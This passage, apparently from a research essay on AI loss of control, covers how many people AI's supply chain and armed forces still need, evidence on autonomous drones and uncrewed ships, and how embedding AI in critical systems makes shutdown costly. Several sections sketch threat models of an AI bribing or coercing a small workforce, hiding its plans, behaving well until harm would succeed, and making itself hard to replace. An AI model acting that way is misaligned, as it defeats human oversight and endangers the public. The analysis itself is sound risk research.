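The reason people keep a task also matters. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) separates two reasons. If computing power is limited, people may keep an essential physical task because automating it would cost too much. If computing power can grow without limit, they keep it only if no amount of computing would let a machine do it. Lee's point that people are cheap to employ is about cost, so it should weaken as AI gets cheaper. The economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that machines eventually do every task that growth depends on. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), people in his model still earn wages, but their share of income shrinks towards zero and the work that only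 they do is inessential.

### Growing bigger and going faster

Hiring more people lets an economy run more projects at once, but it doesn't always finish each one sooner. Suppose a power station takes 100 weeks to build, and for five of those weeks everything else waits while people do work that can't be divided among more people. If machines did the rest instantly, the project would still take five weeks, so it could go at most 20 times faster. With one week of human work, it could go at most 100 times faster. The limit is again 1/*h*, but *h* is now the human share of elapsed time rather than of labour.

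Machines will not work instantly. If they work *k* times as fast as people did, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

If machines become ten times as fast, their 95 weeks of work shrink to 9.5, and the whole project takes 14.5 weeks instead of 100, which is 6.9 times as fast. Cutting the human part from five weeks to one raises this only to 9.2 times. The last few human tasks therefore make little difference to speed until machines are very fast.

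| | People keep 5% | People keep 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Output, if freed workers move to the remaining tasks | 20 times | 100 times |
| Output, if they do not move (Jones and Tonetti, *σ* = 0.3) | 3.6 times | 7.2 times |
| Speed, with machines 10 times as fast as people | 6.9 times | 9.2 times |
| Speed, with infinitely fast machines | 20 times | 100 times |

The same job can have a very different *h* in the two calculations. Suppose 200 builders work for 90 weeks and one inspector then checks the result for ten weeks. The inspector does less than 0.1% of the labour, so with enough trained inspectors output could grow more than a thousandfold. But her work takes up 10% of the time, so no single project could go more than ten times faster.

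Some steps would be slow even without people. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder writes that concrete needs time to harden and new chip plants need time to raise the share of their chips that work.

Delays like these also slow growth in volume. In Binder's simple model, an economy that would grow at a rate of 0.79 a year without delays grows at about 0.49 if all new equipment takes a year to come into use. With that delay, doubling the equipment's productivity raises growth only to about 0.75. A human inspection that held up every new factory for a year would slow growth as much as an equal delay from slow-setting concrete, even if it needed very few inspectors.

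### How many people AI needs

The number of people still needed matters more for human control than their share of the work. Cotra guessed that today's AI systems would need tens of millions of people. Lee gave a similar figure for a society in which AI directed workers through earpieces, but then said he didn't really know.

Cotra then asked Lee about a world where millions of robots did most of the physical work and only thousands of people handled the odd jobs. Lee did not find this plausible. He argued that if an AI needed only a thousand human bodies, it could make do with bad humanoids that broke down every week by constantly repairing or replacing them. This suggests that the number of people needed might not stay in the thousands for long. It could remain in the millions for decades and then fall to zero quite quickly, which would leave little time to react.

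Cotra worries that an AI might bribe or coerce a small workforce. Paying 1,000 people $1 million each would cost $1 billion a year, which a large company could afford, while paying 20 million people the same amount would cost $20 trillion. A small group could also keep the plan secret much more easily. If each accomplice had a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the plan in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exposure that year would be about 10% for a group of 100 and 63% for a group of 1,000. A group of 10,000 would almost certainly be exposed.

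A small group could also help people keep control. A government can protect and monitor 1,000 engineers much more easily than 20 million workers, and if nobody else could repair the machines that print chips, those engineers could stop production by refusing to work. Jones (2026) makes the related point in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damaging just one weak link can be very costly. But a small group would help only if its members were hard to replace. Cotra asks whether the remaining workers would need specialist skills or could simply follow an AI's directions. If they could simply follow directions, an AI could hire somebody else.

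### Attempts to map the people behind AI

Researchers have already mapped parts of the AI production stack.

The Society for Linguistic Anthropology's *Pay No Attention to Those Engineers Behind the Curtain* (2025) describes a "human stack" behind AI chips. TSMC uses diamond saws from Japan, sand from Brazil and North Carolina, and chip-printing machines from the Netherlands. The shape of the light bulbs in its plant is specified so that no particle can fall on a wafer. The essay shows how widely the supply chain spreads but gives no headcount.

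CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used US job postings from January 2010 to February 2026 to estimate the demand for workers who design, train and deploy AI systems. The estimate leaves out the miners, electricians and chip technicians who probably make up most of Cotra's tens of millions of people. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, whose work Chicago Booth describes, followed the supply chain from the mine to the data centre, but measured energy, materials and computing rather than people.

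#### A graded list of technologies

In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) listed 21 technologies that AI would need to sustain itself, including self-repair, spare parts, energy supply and self-replication. He asked versions of ChatGPT and Gemini to grade each from 1 (solvable within a few years) to 5 (possibly more than a century). The models gave separate grades for AI with people on hand, with remote human help, and with no help on Earth or in space.

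In four of the five runs, the grades got worse as human help decreased, and self-replication was among the hardest items. Yamakawa concluded that full independence would probably take more than a century without human support, but that human help could shorten this considerably. In the fifth run, Gemini instead rated most of the technologies easiest for AI alone in space, and estimated that they would take a few decades at most there. Another Gemini run with a similar set-up had produced grades in line with ChatGPT's.

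Yamakawa warns against trusting the grades much, and the same system giving two nearly opposite answers is a good reason not to. The chatbots were also early ones, and machines would hardly need some of the 21 items, such as understanding human ethics, after everyone had died. The figure of a century also doesn't contradict Cotra, who expects people to spend the next ten years helping to automate the stack. The list is more useful than the grades because it includes jobs that a survey of factories could easily miss, such as protecting equipment from weather and animals.

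### What a proper count would have to measure

A first estimate could come from the same kind of input-output tables that Binder uses. Let *d* be the AI services that people want to sustain, and let *x* be the yearly output of every industry that this requires. As before, *Ax* is what industries use up and *Dx* replaces worn-out capital:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *d*

After solving for *x*, a researcher would multiply each industry's output by the number of workers it employs per dollar of output and add up the results. The total would include the miner who supplies the smelter that supplies the cable factory. But it would count every worker, even those whose absence nobody would notice for years.

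The thresholds in Planned Obsolescence suggest that a better test is how much output would fall if particular people left. The answer depends on how long they are away. A data centre's output might fall within weeks of its technicians leaving, but it could run for years on its existing chips after the last chip worker left. A useful measure would therefore give separate figures for absences of a week, a year and a decade, along with how long a replacement would take to train and the minimum number of people each site needs.

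The count also has to include the size of the AI population. Epoch AI's *How Many Digital Workers Could OpenAI Deploy* estimates that OpenAI's hardware could run the equivalent of about 7 million human workers, with a range of 400,000 to 300 million. Simply counting the text that GPT-5 produced each day would have given 80 million. Keeping a small population running on stored spare parts might need far fewer people than making new chips for a growing one.

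Power lines are a harder problem because the same crews serve data centres and everyone else. If data centres use 5% of a region's electricity, it would be sensible to assign them 5% of its line workers for accounting purposes, but they would depend on far more than that, because a line that carried power only to a data centre would still need most of the same repairs.

The workers also need food, housing and medical care. A count that included the farmers and nurses who support them would be much larger than a count of chip technicians and miners alone. As long as AI needed even a few thousand specialists, it would also need the people who kept them alive. It would stop needing both groups once machines could replace the specialists.

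## How far armed forces can operate without people

Armed forces, like factories, combine many jobs that machines could take over separately, including finding the enemy, choosing targets, firing, moving, commanding, supplying, repairing and building weapons. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the US National Defense University, argues that anyone who calls a military system autonomous should specify which of its functions are autonomous and within what limits.

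| Function | What machines do alone | What people still do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Detect and track objects in video and radar | Decide where to look and check doubtful sightings | Strong |
| Choosing targets | Pick from types of target that people set in advance | Choose most targets in today's wars | Strong for air defence, thinner for drones |
| Firing | Steer the last stretch after losing the operator | Usually approve the attack | Strong |
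| Movement | Navigate without satellites and cross open sea | Launch, recover and refuel | Strong for trips of days, not months |
| Command | Combine reports and recommend actions | Set aims and approve plans | Strong |
| Supply | Very little | Load vehicles and mostly steer them remotely | Moderate |
| Repair | Work around some electrical faults | Nearly everything | Mostly makers' statements |
| Arms production | Single steps, as in other factories | Assemble, test and modify weapons | Strong |

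Machines have therefore gone furthest in the jobs closest to the enemy.

### How jamming made drones more autonomous

The typical attack drone in Ukraine is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers using video from its camera. Most need a radio link, which both armies jam. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer, flew with a Ukrainian FPV team until early 2025 and left a bit disillusioned by how easily jamming could throw the drones off course. Axe (2026) argues in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that AI has since largely solved this problem.

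The solution is called target lock. The Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal described how it works in August 2026:

1. The pilot finds an object and marks it on the screen.
2. Software on the drone tracks the object and keeps correcting the drone's course.
3. If the link fails, the drone carries on until it hits.

One Ukrainian company sells the TFL-1, a module that adds target lock to many kinds of drone. The US-supplied Hornet also has target lock, partly because its satellite link can drop out in a steep dive. Other software compares a drone's camera view with stored satellite pictures, so the drone can navigate when the enemy jams GPS. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones to Russian air bases in trucks. When the drones lost their signal, they continued along programmed routes and hit the targets people had chosen.

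Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* quotes the Institute for the Study of War as saying that neither side was using AI drones on a large scale at the time. Axe writes that FPV drones began to get AI guidance in large numbers during 2025 and longer-range winged drones followed in 2026. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports President Zelensky's announcement that strikes beyond 20 kilometres had quadrupled between February and April 2026. Ukraine was also building more drones, so AI may explain only part of the rise.

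Armed forces can counter jamming without making their drones autonomous. Ukrainian units also steer drones through long fibre-optic cables, as Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn note in *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*. Radio noise can't affect a cable, so the pilot stays in control for the whole flight.

Target lock removes only a little of the human work. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says it takes three to six people to hit one target with one FPV drone, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer to prepare the explosive and a commander to approve the attack. Ukraine's defence ministry says its technology automates up to 95% of the work of intercepting an enemy drone, with the operator only choosing the target. But that figure presumably excludes the work of the people who charge the interceptor, arm it and carry it to the launch site.

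### Drones that choose their own targets

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two other people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, it chose the exact target itself, probably the propane tanks, but crashed into a wall on the way.

Russia lets some drones choose a target within a small area, and the evidence for this is unusually good. Kramer reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that wreckage from this attack and others in the same city contained Nvidia minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas. The drone's computer was unencrypted, so Ukrainian officials could see its stored pictures of the route and the kinds of object the drone had learned to attack. The wreckage doesn't show that the drones choose or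 aim well, and the one that killed the three Ukrainians missed its target.

Ukrainian specialists found that Russia's V2U drones had no parts that would let an operator control them but had enough computing power to recognise targets. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* therefore concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat. *Defining Autonomy* sets a stricter standard, that a drone must work out for itself how to achieve a goal it is given, and finds that nobody has fielded one that meets it. The V2U comes closest because it may need no operator after take-off, but people still decide where to send it.

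According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), one Ukrainian drone developer claims that ten Ukrainian drones cut their own communication links near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, then searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them. Kyiv hasn't confirmed this. Ukraine's official policy is that people choose the targets. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, suggests that full autonomy may be technically possible in Ukraine but is hardly desirable for the army.

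ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that several US air-defence systems, including the Navy's Phalanx gun and Aegis system and the Army's Patriot missiles, have been able to select and engage targets under defined conditions for decades. Identifying targets is easier for these systems than for a drone over a city, because the sky is mostly empty and few things move like an incoming missile. Even so, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003, killing both crew members, after its software mistook the plane for a missile.

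### Swarms

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with each other. Ukraine fired almost 800 drones at Russia in one attack in August 2026, two days after a similar one, according to *The Moscow region is hit by almost 800 drones* (Arhirova and Hatton, 2026). The size of the attack alone doesn't show that the drones shared out targets or reacted to each other's losses.

There is much less evidence for real swarms. V2U drones have flown in groups and seem to use painted markings to keep track of each other. Since 2021, the Russian drone company Kronshtadt has advertised a system in which one uncrewed jet would direct up to ten smaller drones and reassign their tasks in flight. CSIS found no sign that Russia had fielded it, even though Russia readily tries half-finished weapons in combat. By August 2025, industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

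The US military is still finding out which ways of fighting with AI work. Its Swarm Forge project pairs combat units with technology companies to discover and test them, according to Shephard Media's *US pledges to become “AI-first warfighting force”*.

Swarms would let one pilot control more drones, but someone would still have to prepare each one. Suppose a team has one pilot and one engineer, and the engineer needs ten minutes to arm each drone. Even if software let the pilot fly ten drones at once, the team could still launch only six an hour.

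### AI pilots and uncrewed wingmen

AI can also fly fighter jets. In May and June 2025, software from the German company Helsing flew a Swedish Gripen E in three long-range practice combats, the last against a real aircraft. The software manoeuvred the jet and told the pilot when to fire. The pilot sat in the cockpit throughout and could take over.

Several air forces are developing uncrewed wingmen, jets that fly alongside crewed fighters and carry extra sensors or missiles. The first two American prototypes, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, flew in August and October 2025. In December 2025, Boeing's MQ-28 destroyed a jet-powered target drone over Australia with an air-to-air missile. A crewed fighter supplied targeting data, and the crew of a radar plane authorised the shot. This is good evidence that an uncrewed jet can fight as part of a team, but the test did not show how it would perform against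 an enemy that fights back.

Ground crews launch, fuel and repair these aircraft and load their missiles, as they do for any other jet. But when the US Air Force chose Beale, a base in California, as the first home for its uncrewed wingmen, it expected to need substantially fewer people than for other aircraft, partly because the wingmen would not have to fly every day to stay ready. Human pilots need constant practice, and every practice flight makes work for mechanics. The software can be trained in a simulator instead.

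### A ship with nowhere for a crew

The most direct test of machinery without people is the *Defiant*, a 180-foot ship that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, designed with no provision for anyone on board. It has no beds, galley or passageways. DARPA intends it to operate for up to a year without human intervention, though MarineLink's *Arc to Supply Power Management, Electrical Systems for USV Defiant* (2026) gives 90 days.

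DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo* reports that the ship *Defiant* entered the Pacific on 4 September 2025 and reached Port Hueneme, California, after travelling more than 1,100 nautical miles in five days. There it entered and left harbour and docked several times under its own control. It also tested refuelling at sea with nobody aboard, though the test used water instead of fuel and the supply ship had a crew. After another 1,000 nautical miles, it went to Long Beach, where engineers worked on its reliability over the winter. It returned to the water in February 2026 and was still in acceptance trials in late March.

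Five days is far short of 90 days, let alone a year. DARPA's programme manager, Greg Avicola, says reliability becomes the hardest problem once nobody is on board to maintain the machinery. A crew continually fixes small faults before they become large ones. Arc, which is supplying a new electrical system, says it will detect and resolve faults without human help and allow remote restarts where a technician was once needed. Resolving a fault probably means switching to working circuits. Nothing on the *Defiant* can replace a cracked pipe, so shipyard workers will have to do that.

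Other uncrewed vessels are already in service. In June, one of the US Navy's small drone boats rescued a helicopter crew from the sea, in an apparent first (Novelly 2026, *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea*). In October, the Navy sent an uncrewed vessel to support an aircraft carrier and its escorts for the first time (Vincent 2026, *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*). It has also ordered 30 medium-sized uncrewed vessels at about $40 million each (Ceder 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*). People in ports or on other ships will still have to service and arm them.

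### Command without a large staff

Command may be easier to automate than repair because it involves no physical work. Ukraine uses about 400 types of drone and keeps track of them with a program called Delta, which volunteers started in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers. Delta now combines reports from drones, satellites, microphones and civilians, distinguishes friendly forces from enemy ones, and keeps drones out of each other's way. The United States built its better-known Maven system to find targets, and CSIS doubts that it can easily grow into software that directs thousands of drones.

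Some AI programs advise commanders and pass on their orders. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* reports that AI can now combine intelligence and recommend actions in minutes instead of days. It proposes replacing the US military's large headquarters staffs, which are still in place, with smaller ones that use AI.

An army could therefore hand over many decisions to AI while employing almost as many people as before. Soldiers would load shells and drive lorries on a machine's instructions, like the workers with earpieces that Cotra and Lee imagine.

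### Supply, repair and arms production

Ukraine uses ground robots to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, and lay and clear mines. Most of them need a continuous link to an operator, and a soldier has to load them. Armies also have to move fuel and ammunition over hundreds of kilometres. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center urges the Pentagon to adopt self-driving vehicles to supply troops, which suggests that the Pentagon does not yet use them routinely.

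Repair is even less automated. No force has publicly shown machines that can find a damaged drone, replace its motor and return it to service. In Ukrainian units, engineers work beside the pilots and constantly modify the drones.

Arms production can reach large volumes without being highly automated. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that Ukraine made four million drones and other robotic systems in 2025 and was on course for five to six million in 2026, yet many come from small workshops. A photograph in GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* shows a volunteer assembling FPV drones in one of these workshops in February 2026. About 38% of Ukraine's drones relied on Chinese components in 2025, down from nearly all in the first year of the war.

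Horowitz and colleagues think the workshops have helped Ukraine keep producing, because Russia can't stop production by bombing a single plant. A large lights-out factory would need fewer workers but would be a much better target. A country at war might therefore keep more people in production than it technically needed.

### Fighters and the people behind them

Automating the fighters would save fewer people than it might seem, because so much of a force is support. If machines replaced every soldier in the armoured brigade that CBO studied and nothing else changed, its support and overhead would still take about 12,290 people, or three-quarters of the original total.

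A force of machines would still need mechanics, though not food, housing or doctors. In the Congressional Budget Office's 2021 figures, a Reaper drone squadron needed about four-fifths as many people as an F-16 squadron, counting support and overhead.

Drones may even create work. Russia's government expects the country to need a million drone specialists by 2030, though that number includes civilian jobs.

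### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon wants to bring its scattered drone programmes together. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the military's 12th combatant command. Combatant commands are the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or for a particular kind of operation.

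A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the deadline for the Autonomous Warfare Command's initial operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January. Congress must pass a law to create a new combatant command, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

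Despite its name, the command's approved mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and unmanned weapons do not necessarily fire without a human decision. A Reaper drone has nobody on board, but a person on the ground decides on each strike, whereas a Phalanx gun can open fire by itself from a destroyer with 300 sailors aboard. The command would handle many aircraft like the Reaper, and the announcement doesn't show that the Pentagon has decided to let them choose their own targets.

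It also doesn't mean the force will need few people. The same memo set a 4 December deadline for directing the services on new career fields in robotics.

The Pentagon requested about $54 billion for 2027 for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that buys and develops autonomous systems and started in late 2025 with $225 million. Deliveries have been slower. By around June 2026, companies had shipped fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 drones that the Pentagon had ordered through another programme, Drone Dominance. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reports that an earlier effort, Replicator, aimed to field thousands of autonomous vehicles by 2026.

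### Russia and China

The best evidence of self-targeting drones in combat comes from Russia, but each claim still needs checking. Reports said an upgraded version of Russia's Lancet attack drone had guided itself onto fast-moving targets, including Ukrainian drone boats. Ukrainian specialists who examined the footage thought a person had probably steered it. A Lancet operator described a feature called "Ira" that he can switch on for the final approach, which sounds much like Ukraine's target lock.

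China has shown a wider range of machines, but it hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so there is almost no battlefield evidence of how they perform. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, it displayed uncrewed combat jets, large uncrewed submarines and four-legged robots. In January 2026, state television reported that a single soldier could supervise a swarm of more than 200 drones. This may well be true of a planned test, but it doesn't show how the swarm would perform under jamming or how many people it took to prepare the drones.

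Industry may be China's greater advantage. China already supplies many of the parts in other countries' drones and has far more factory robots than any other country. In a long war, a country that could replace its drones quickly might not need the most intelligent ones, but its factories would still need people.

### Why war is harder to automate than a factory

Unlike a factory robot, a military machine faces an enemy that constantly adapts to confuse it. When Ukraine jammed satellite navigation, Russia began fitting its long-range Geran drones with stored pictures of the terrain (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*). When Ukraine became better at stopping propeller-driven drones, Russia switched increasingly to jet-powered ones. Ukrainian intelligence estimated in August 2026 that Russia was making about 3,000 of them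 a month (Kyiv Independent, *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*).

Soldiers adapt in simpler ways too. Ukrainian troops increasingly move supplies at night, in bad weather or under trees, which makes them harder to spot with Russian drones. People usually notice these changes and redesign their weapons in response. A force without people would need machines that could do this in addition to flying and shooting.

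Changing tactics also make data scarce. Pictures of last year's vehicles are less useful once the enemy has covered its vehicles with nets. To deal with this problem, Kronshtadt sells a system that retrains drone software on a unit's own recent footage. Ukraine has an enormous supply of video from its small drones, which struck more than 800,000 targets in 2025, according to Osborne's *Ukraine Uses 80% Drones For Russian Target Strikes*. No one has comparable recordings of a modern war between large navies, so software that works in Ukraine may not work in a naval war in the Pacific.

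Another problem is that a drone with jammed communications can't call a person for help the way a stuck warehouse robot can. Electronic interference recently sent one of Ukraine's drone boats off course, and it exploded in a Romanian port. Jamming therefore gives armies a strong reason to use autonomous machines in places where nobody can correct their mistakes.

### Why war may be easier

Armies also accept losing machines, which makes war much easier to automate in one respect. A robot that failed four times out of five would be useless on a production line. But a Hornet drone costs less than $10,000 to make, so if one in five hit its target, each hit would cost less than $50,000 in drones. That could be a bargain if the target was a loaded fuel truck or a radar.

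A drone that flies only once never needs a mechanic after launch, so Lee's worry about worn-out robot elbows hardly applies to it. But the army has to keep replacing these drones, which moves most of the work from the repair shop to the factory.

Losing people is much worse than losing machines. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the United States used 155 aircraft and hundreds of people to rescue its crew of two. An uncrewed jet would not have required a rescue.

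Speed is also an advantage in war. Hill and Gerras quote Frank Kendall, then the US Air Force secretary, as saying, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Kendall's claim is too strong as a general rule, since people have chosen most of the targets in Ukraine and neither side has lost the war because of it. It is more convincing for missile defence, where a ship may have only seconds to react. Machines also don't tire. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* argues that they could keep up pressure during the lulls when human opponents now recover.

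These advantages help far more with attacking than with running an army. Armies can accept drones that often miss, but not robots that often load missiles incorrectly. They could therefore keep needing people for support work for some time after firing is automated.

### The rung that armed forces have reached

Some weapons are on the second rung of the ladder, where AI operates a machine and people maintain it. They include air-defence systems, the V2U and, for voyages of a few days, the *Defiant*. Armed forces as a whole are mostly on the lowest rung or below it. Software helps choose targets and assign units, while people do most of the physical work.

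By Cotra's thresholds, war, like farming, depends heavily on machines but is still nowhere near able to continue without people. Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, so losing them would be disastrous for either army. If the people disappeared instead, the drones already in the air might finish their attacks, and some air-defence batteries might keep firing until they ran out of missiles, but the rest of the drones would go unused.

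An exercise could show whether a force had reached the third rung, where machines also handle maintenance and repair. Referees would close an airfield to people for 30 days and require its drones to fly a set number of missions each day. Machines would have to refuel and rearm the drones between flights. The referees would damage randomly chosen motors and sensors, and a human team would jam signals and change its tactics every few days. The force would pass if its drones flew as many missions in the last week as in the first, without remote operators doing the work.

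At sea, a useful first sign would be one crewless ship refuelling another. To reach the third rung, a machine would have to replace a broken part. A year at sea by a *Defiant* would not be enough, because it might only show that the ship's parts were very reliable.

To reach the top rung, the airfield would also have to get its replacement drones from a supply chain that runs without people. No army has announced a plan to try this.

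## How building AI into critical systems changes the risk

Factories and armed forces still need people for most physical work, but that does not guarantee that people control them. A power company could keep all its line workers and still be unable to switch off the software that balances its grid without blacking out a city. The danger an AI system poses therefore depends on where people have installed it as well as on how capable it is.

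### Direct access to machines

If an AI only gives advice, a person has to act on it before it can do harm. For about two years, AI recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and staff decided whether to apply them. In 2018, Google let the AI change the settings itself, within safety limits, and kept an older controller ready to take over. Google reported large energy savings, but staff no longer checked each setting before it took effect. Military systems differ in the same way: some software only marks an incoming missile on a screen, while a Phalanx gun shoots at it.

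An AI with direct access to a critical system needs fewer steps to cause harm. Suppose an AI in an office would need to complete 100 steps in a row to cut off a city's electricity, with a 95% chance of getting each step right. It would succeed about 0.6% of the time. If the power company had already put it in charge of the grid and only three steps remained, the same AI would succeed about 86% of the time. Direct access also makes accidental errors more harmful, since misreading a number could lead the AI to disconnect a hospital rather than write a bad memo.

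### Action faster than review

When a fast system does harm, the total is roughly the harm per minute multiplied by the minutes people take to notice and stop it. In August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital started using faulty software, which was not AI and had no aims of its own, and lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, or around $10 million a minute.

Hiring more reviewers helps only a little. If an AI takes 10,000 actions an hour and a person needs a minute to check each one, that person can check 0.6% of them. A small sample will probably reveal a recurring fault but will usually miss a single disastrous action. Delaying the few actions that nobody can reverse would help more. A factory can often wait ten minutes before opening a valve, but a warship under missile attack can't. Officers who approve targets quickly may barely be reviewing them.

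### Loss of human skill

People get worse at jobs that machines do for them. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The aircraft could still fly, but the crew had little practice flying by hand at that altitude. They stalled it, and all 228 people on board died.

Armed forces can also lose skills they hand over to machines. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation had made it seem unnecessary. It brought the lessons back in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellites. The decision was easy to reverse because the method was in books and some people still knew it. The tacit knowledge of a chip plant's engineers would be much harder to recover.

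Skills can disappear without anyone deciding to abandon them. If 5% of the people who can run a plant by hand retire each year and nobody replaces them, half will be gone in about 14 years. A very reliable AI could make this worse, because staff would almost never have to take over.

### One fault in many places

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and some hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the computers one at a time.

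If 1,000 factories use different control software and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year, about ten will fail each year and the other 990 can make up for them. If they all use the same AI model and any fault affects every copy, there is a 1% chance each year that all 1,000 will fail together. The average number of failures is the same, but the second arrangement could leave a country without steel or medicine. An army whose drones all used one model would face a similar danger, because an enemy who found something the model misidentifies could exploit it against the whole fleet.

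### The rising cost of switching off

Stopping a critical system can do serious damage. The molten metal in an aluminium smelter starts to solidify within hours of losing power, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. As more of a country's industry depends on an AI system, turning it off would do more damage, especially if nobody remembers how to do the work without it.

A simple rule shows why this matters. Let *p* be the chance of a disaster if the system keeps running, *H* the harm it would do and *C* the cost of the outage. Stopping pays if:

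*p* × *H* > *C*

If the disaster would do $1 trillion of harm, the results are:

| Cost of the outage | Stopping pays if the chance of disaster is above |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.1% |
| $10 billion | 1% |
| $100 billion | 10% |
| $1 trillion | 100%, so never |

If shutting down an AI system would cause an outage costing $1 billion, a fairly weak warning sign is enough to justify it. If the outage would cost $100 billion, the operator would need to believe the chance of disaster was at least one in ten, and might not get evidence that strong in time. People could therefore have a working off switch and still have good reasons not to use it.

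Aviation offers a partial precedent. After a Boeing 737 Max crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, the US regulator estimated that the type could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix its software. The regulator warned pilots about the problem but let airlines keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second crash in March 2019 killed 157 people, and the United States then grounded the type for 20 months. Suspending the software behind a national power grid would be far more disruptive than grounding one type of airliner.

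#### What the calculation leaves out

The rule treats shutdown as all or nothing. Suppose that *p* is 5%, *H* is $1 trillion and a full shutdown costs $100 billion. The shutdown isn't worthwhile, because it prevents only $50 billion of expected harm. But isolating the tenth of the system where the fault appeared might cost $10 billion and remove 80% of the risk. That would prevent $40 billion of expected harm, so it is clearly worthwhile. Systems that engineers have divided into separate parts are therefore much easier to control.

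Backups lower *C*. If a backup could do 90% of the work, a full shutdown would cost $10 billion instead of $100 billion, and at a 5% risk the operator should stop. The backup would save $40 billion each time such a warning occurred. If that happened once every 20 years, the backup would be worth up to $2 billion a year, but the money would look wasted in the 19 years without a warning.

Who pays for a disaster also matters. A company worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, even if a disaster costs everyone else $1 trillion. If shutting down its AI system would cost the company $1 billion, it would do so only when the chance of disaster passed 2%, although society would want it to do so at 0.1%.

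Integration also raises *H*, since an AI that runs more factories can do more damage. If *H* and *C* both grow tenfold, the threshold for stopping stays the same, but the expected harm from continuing is ten times as large. The rule also assumes that a shutdown would prevent the disaster. If there is only a 50% chance that it would, the threshold doubles. An army might also fear an enemy attack while its systems were off, which would make *C* very large just when an error could start a wider war.

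### Which dangers need a misaligned AI

| Effect of integration | How it does harm without misaligned AI | What misaligned AI would add |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | A bug, bad data or a hacker moves the machinery | Harm that the AI intends |
| Action faster than review | An error spreads before anyone notices | Good behaviour until a harmful act would succeed |
| Loss of skill | People stop practising because the AI works well | Advice that encourages people to rely on it |
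| Shared faults | One bad update disables every copy | Many copies working together |
| Cost of switching off | Customers come to depend on the service | Deliberate efforts to become harder to replace |

None of these dangers requires misaligned AI. The loss of skill and the disruption from switching the AI off grow even when nothing goes wrong. These two dangers could lead to the passive loss of control discussed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* inside a single power company, without the wider loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Only active resistance by the AI would require misalignment. But misalignment would make all five dangers worse, because an AI with its own aims could wait for a moment when a failure would do harm, while a random fault might happen at a harmless time.

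### The Loss of Control Playbook

It is hard to predict which abilities would make an AI uncontrollable. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research known as the Loss of Control Playbook, therefore concentrate on things that people can decide today. They ask three questions about any AI system:

- **Where is it?** An AI that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps aim its weapons. Stix and colleagues call a setting high-stakes if failures there would do severe damage and could spread before anyone had time to respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research.
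- **What can it reach?** They call these opportunities affordances. An AI without access to email can't send any, however well it writes.
- **What may it do?** An AI might be able to read a social media site but have no permission to post there.

At a power station, for example, a company could let an AI read every sensor but change only the cooling settings, and only within fixed limits. Stix and colleagues would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

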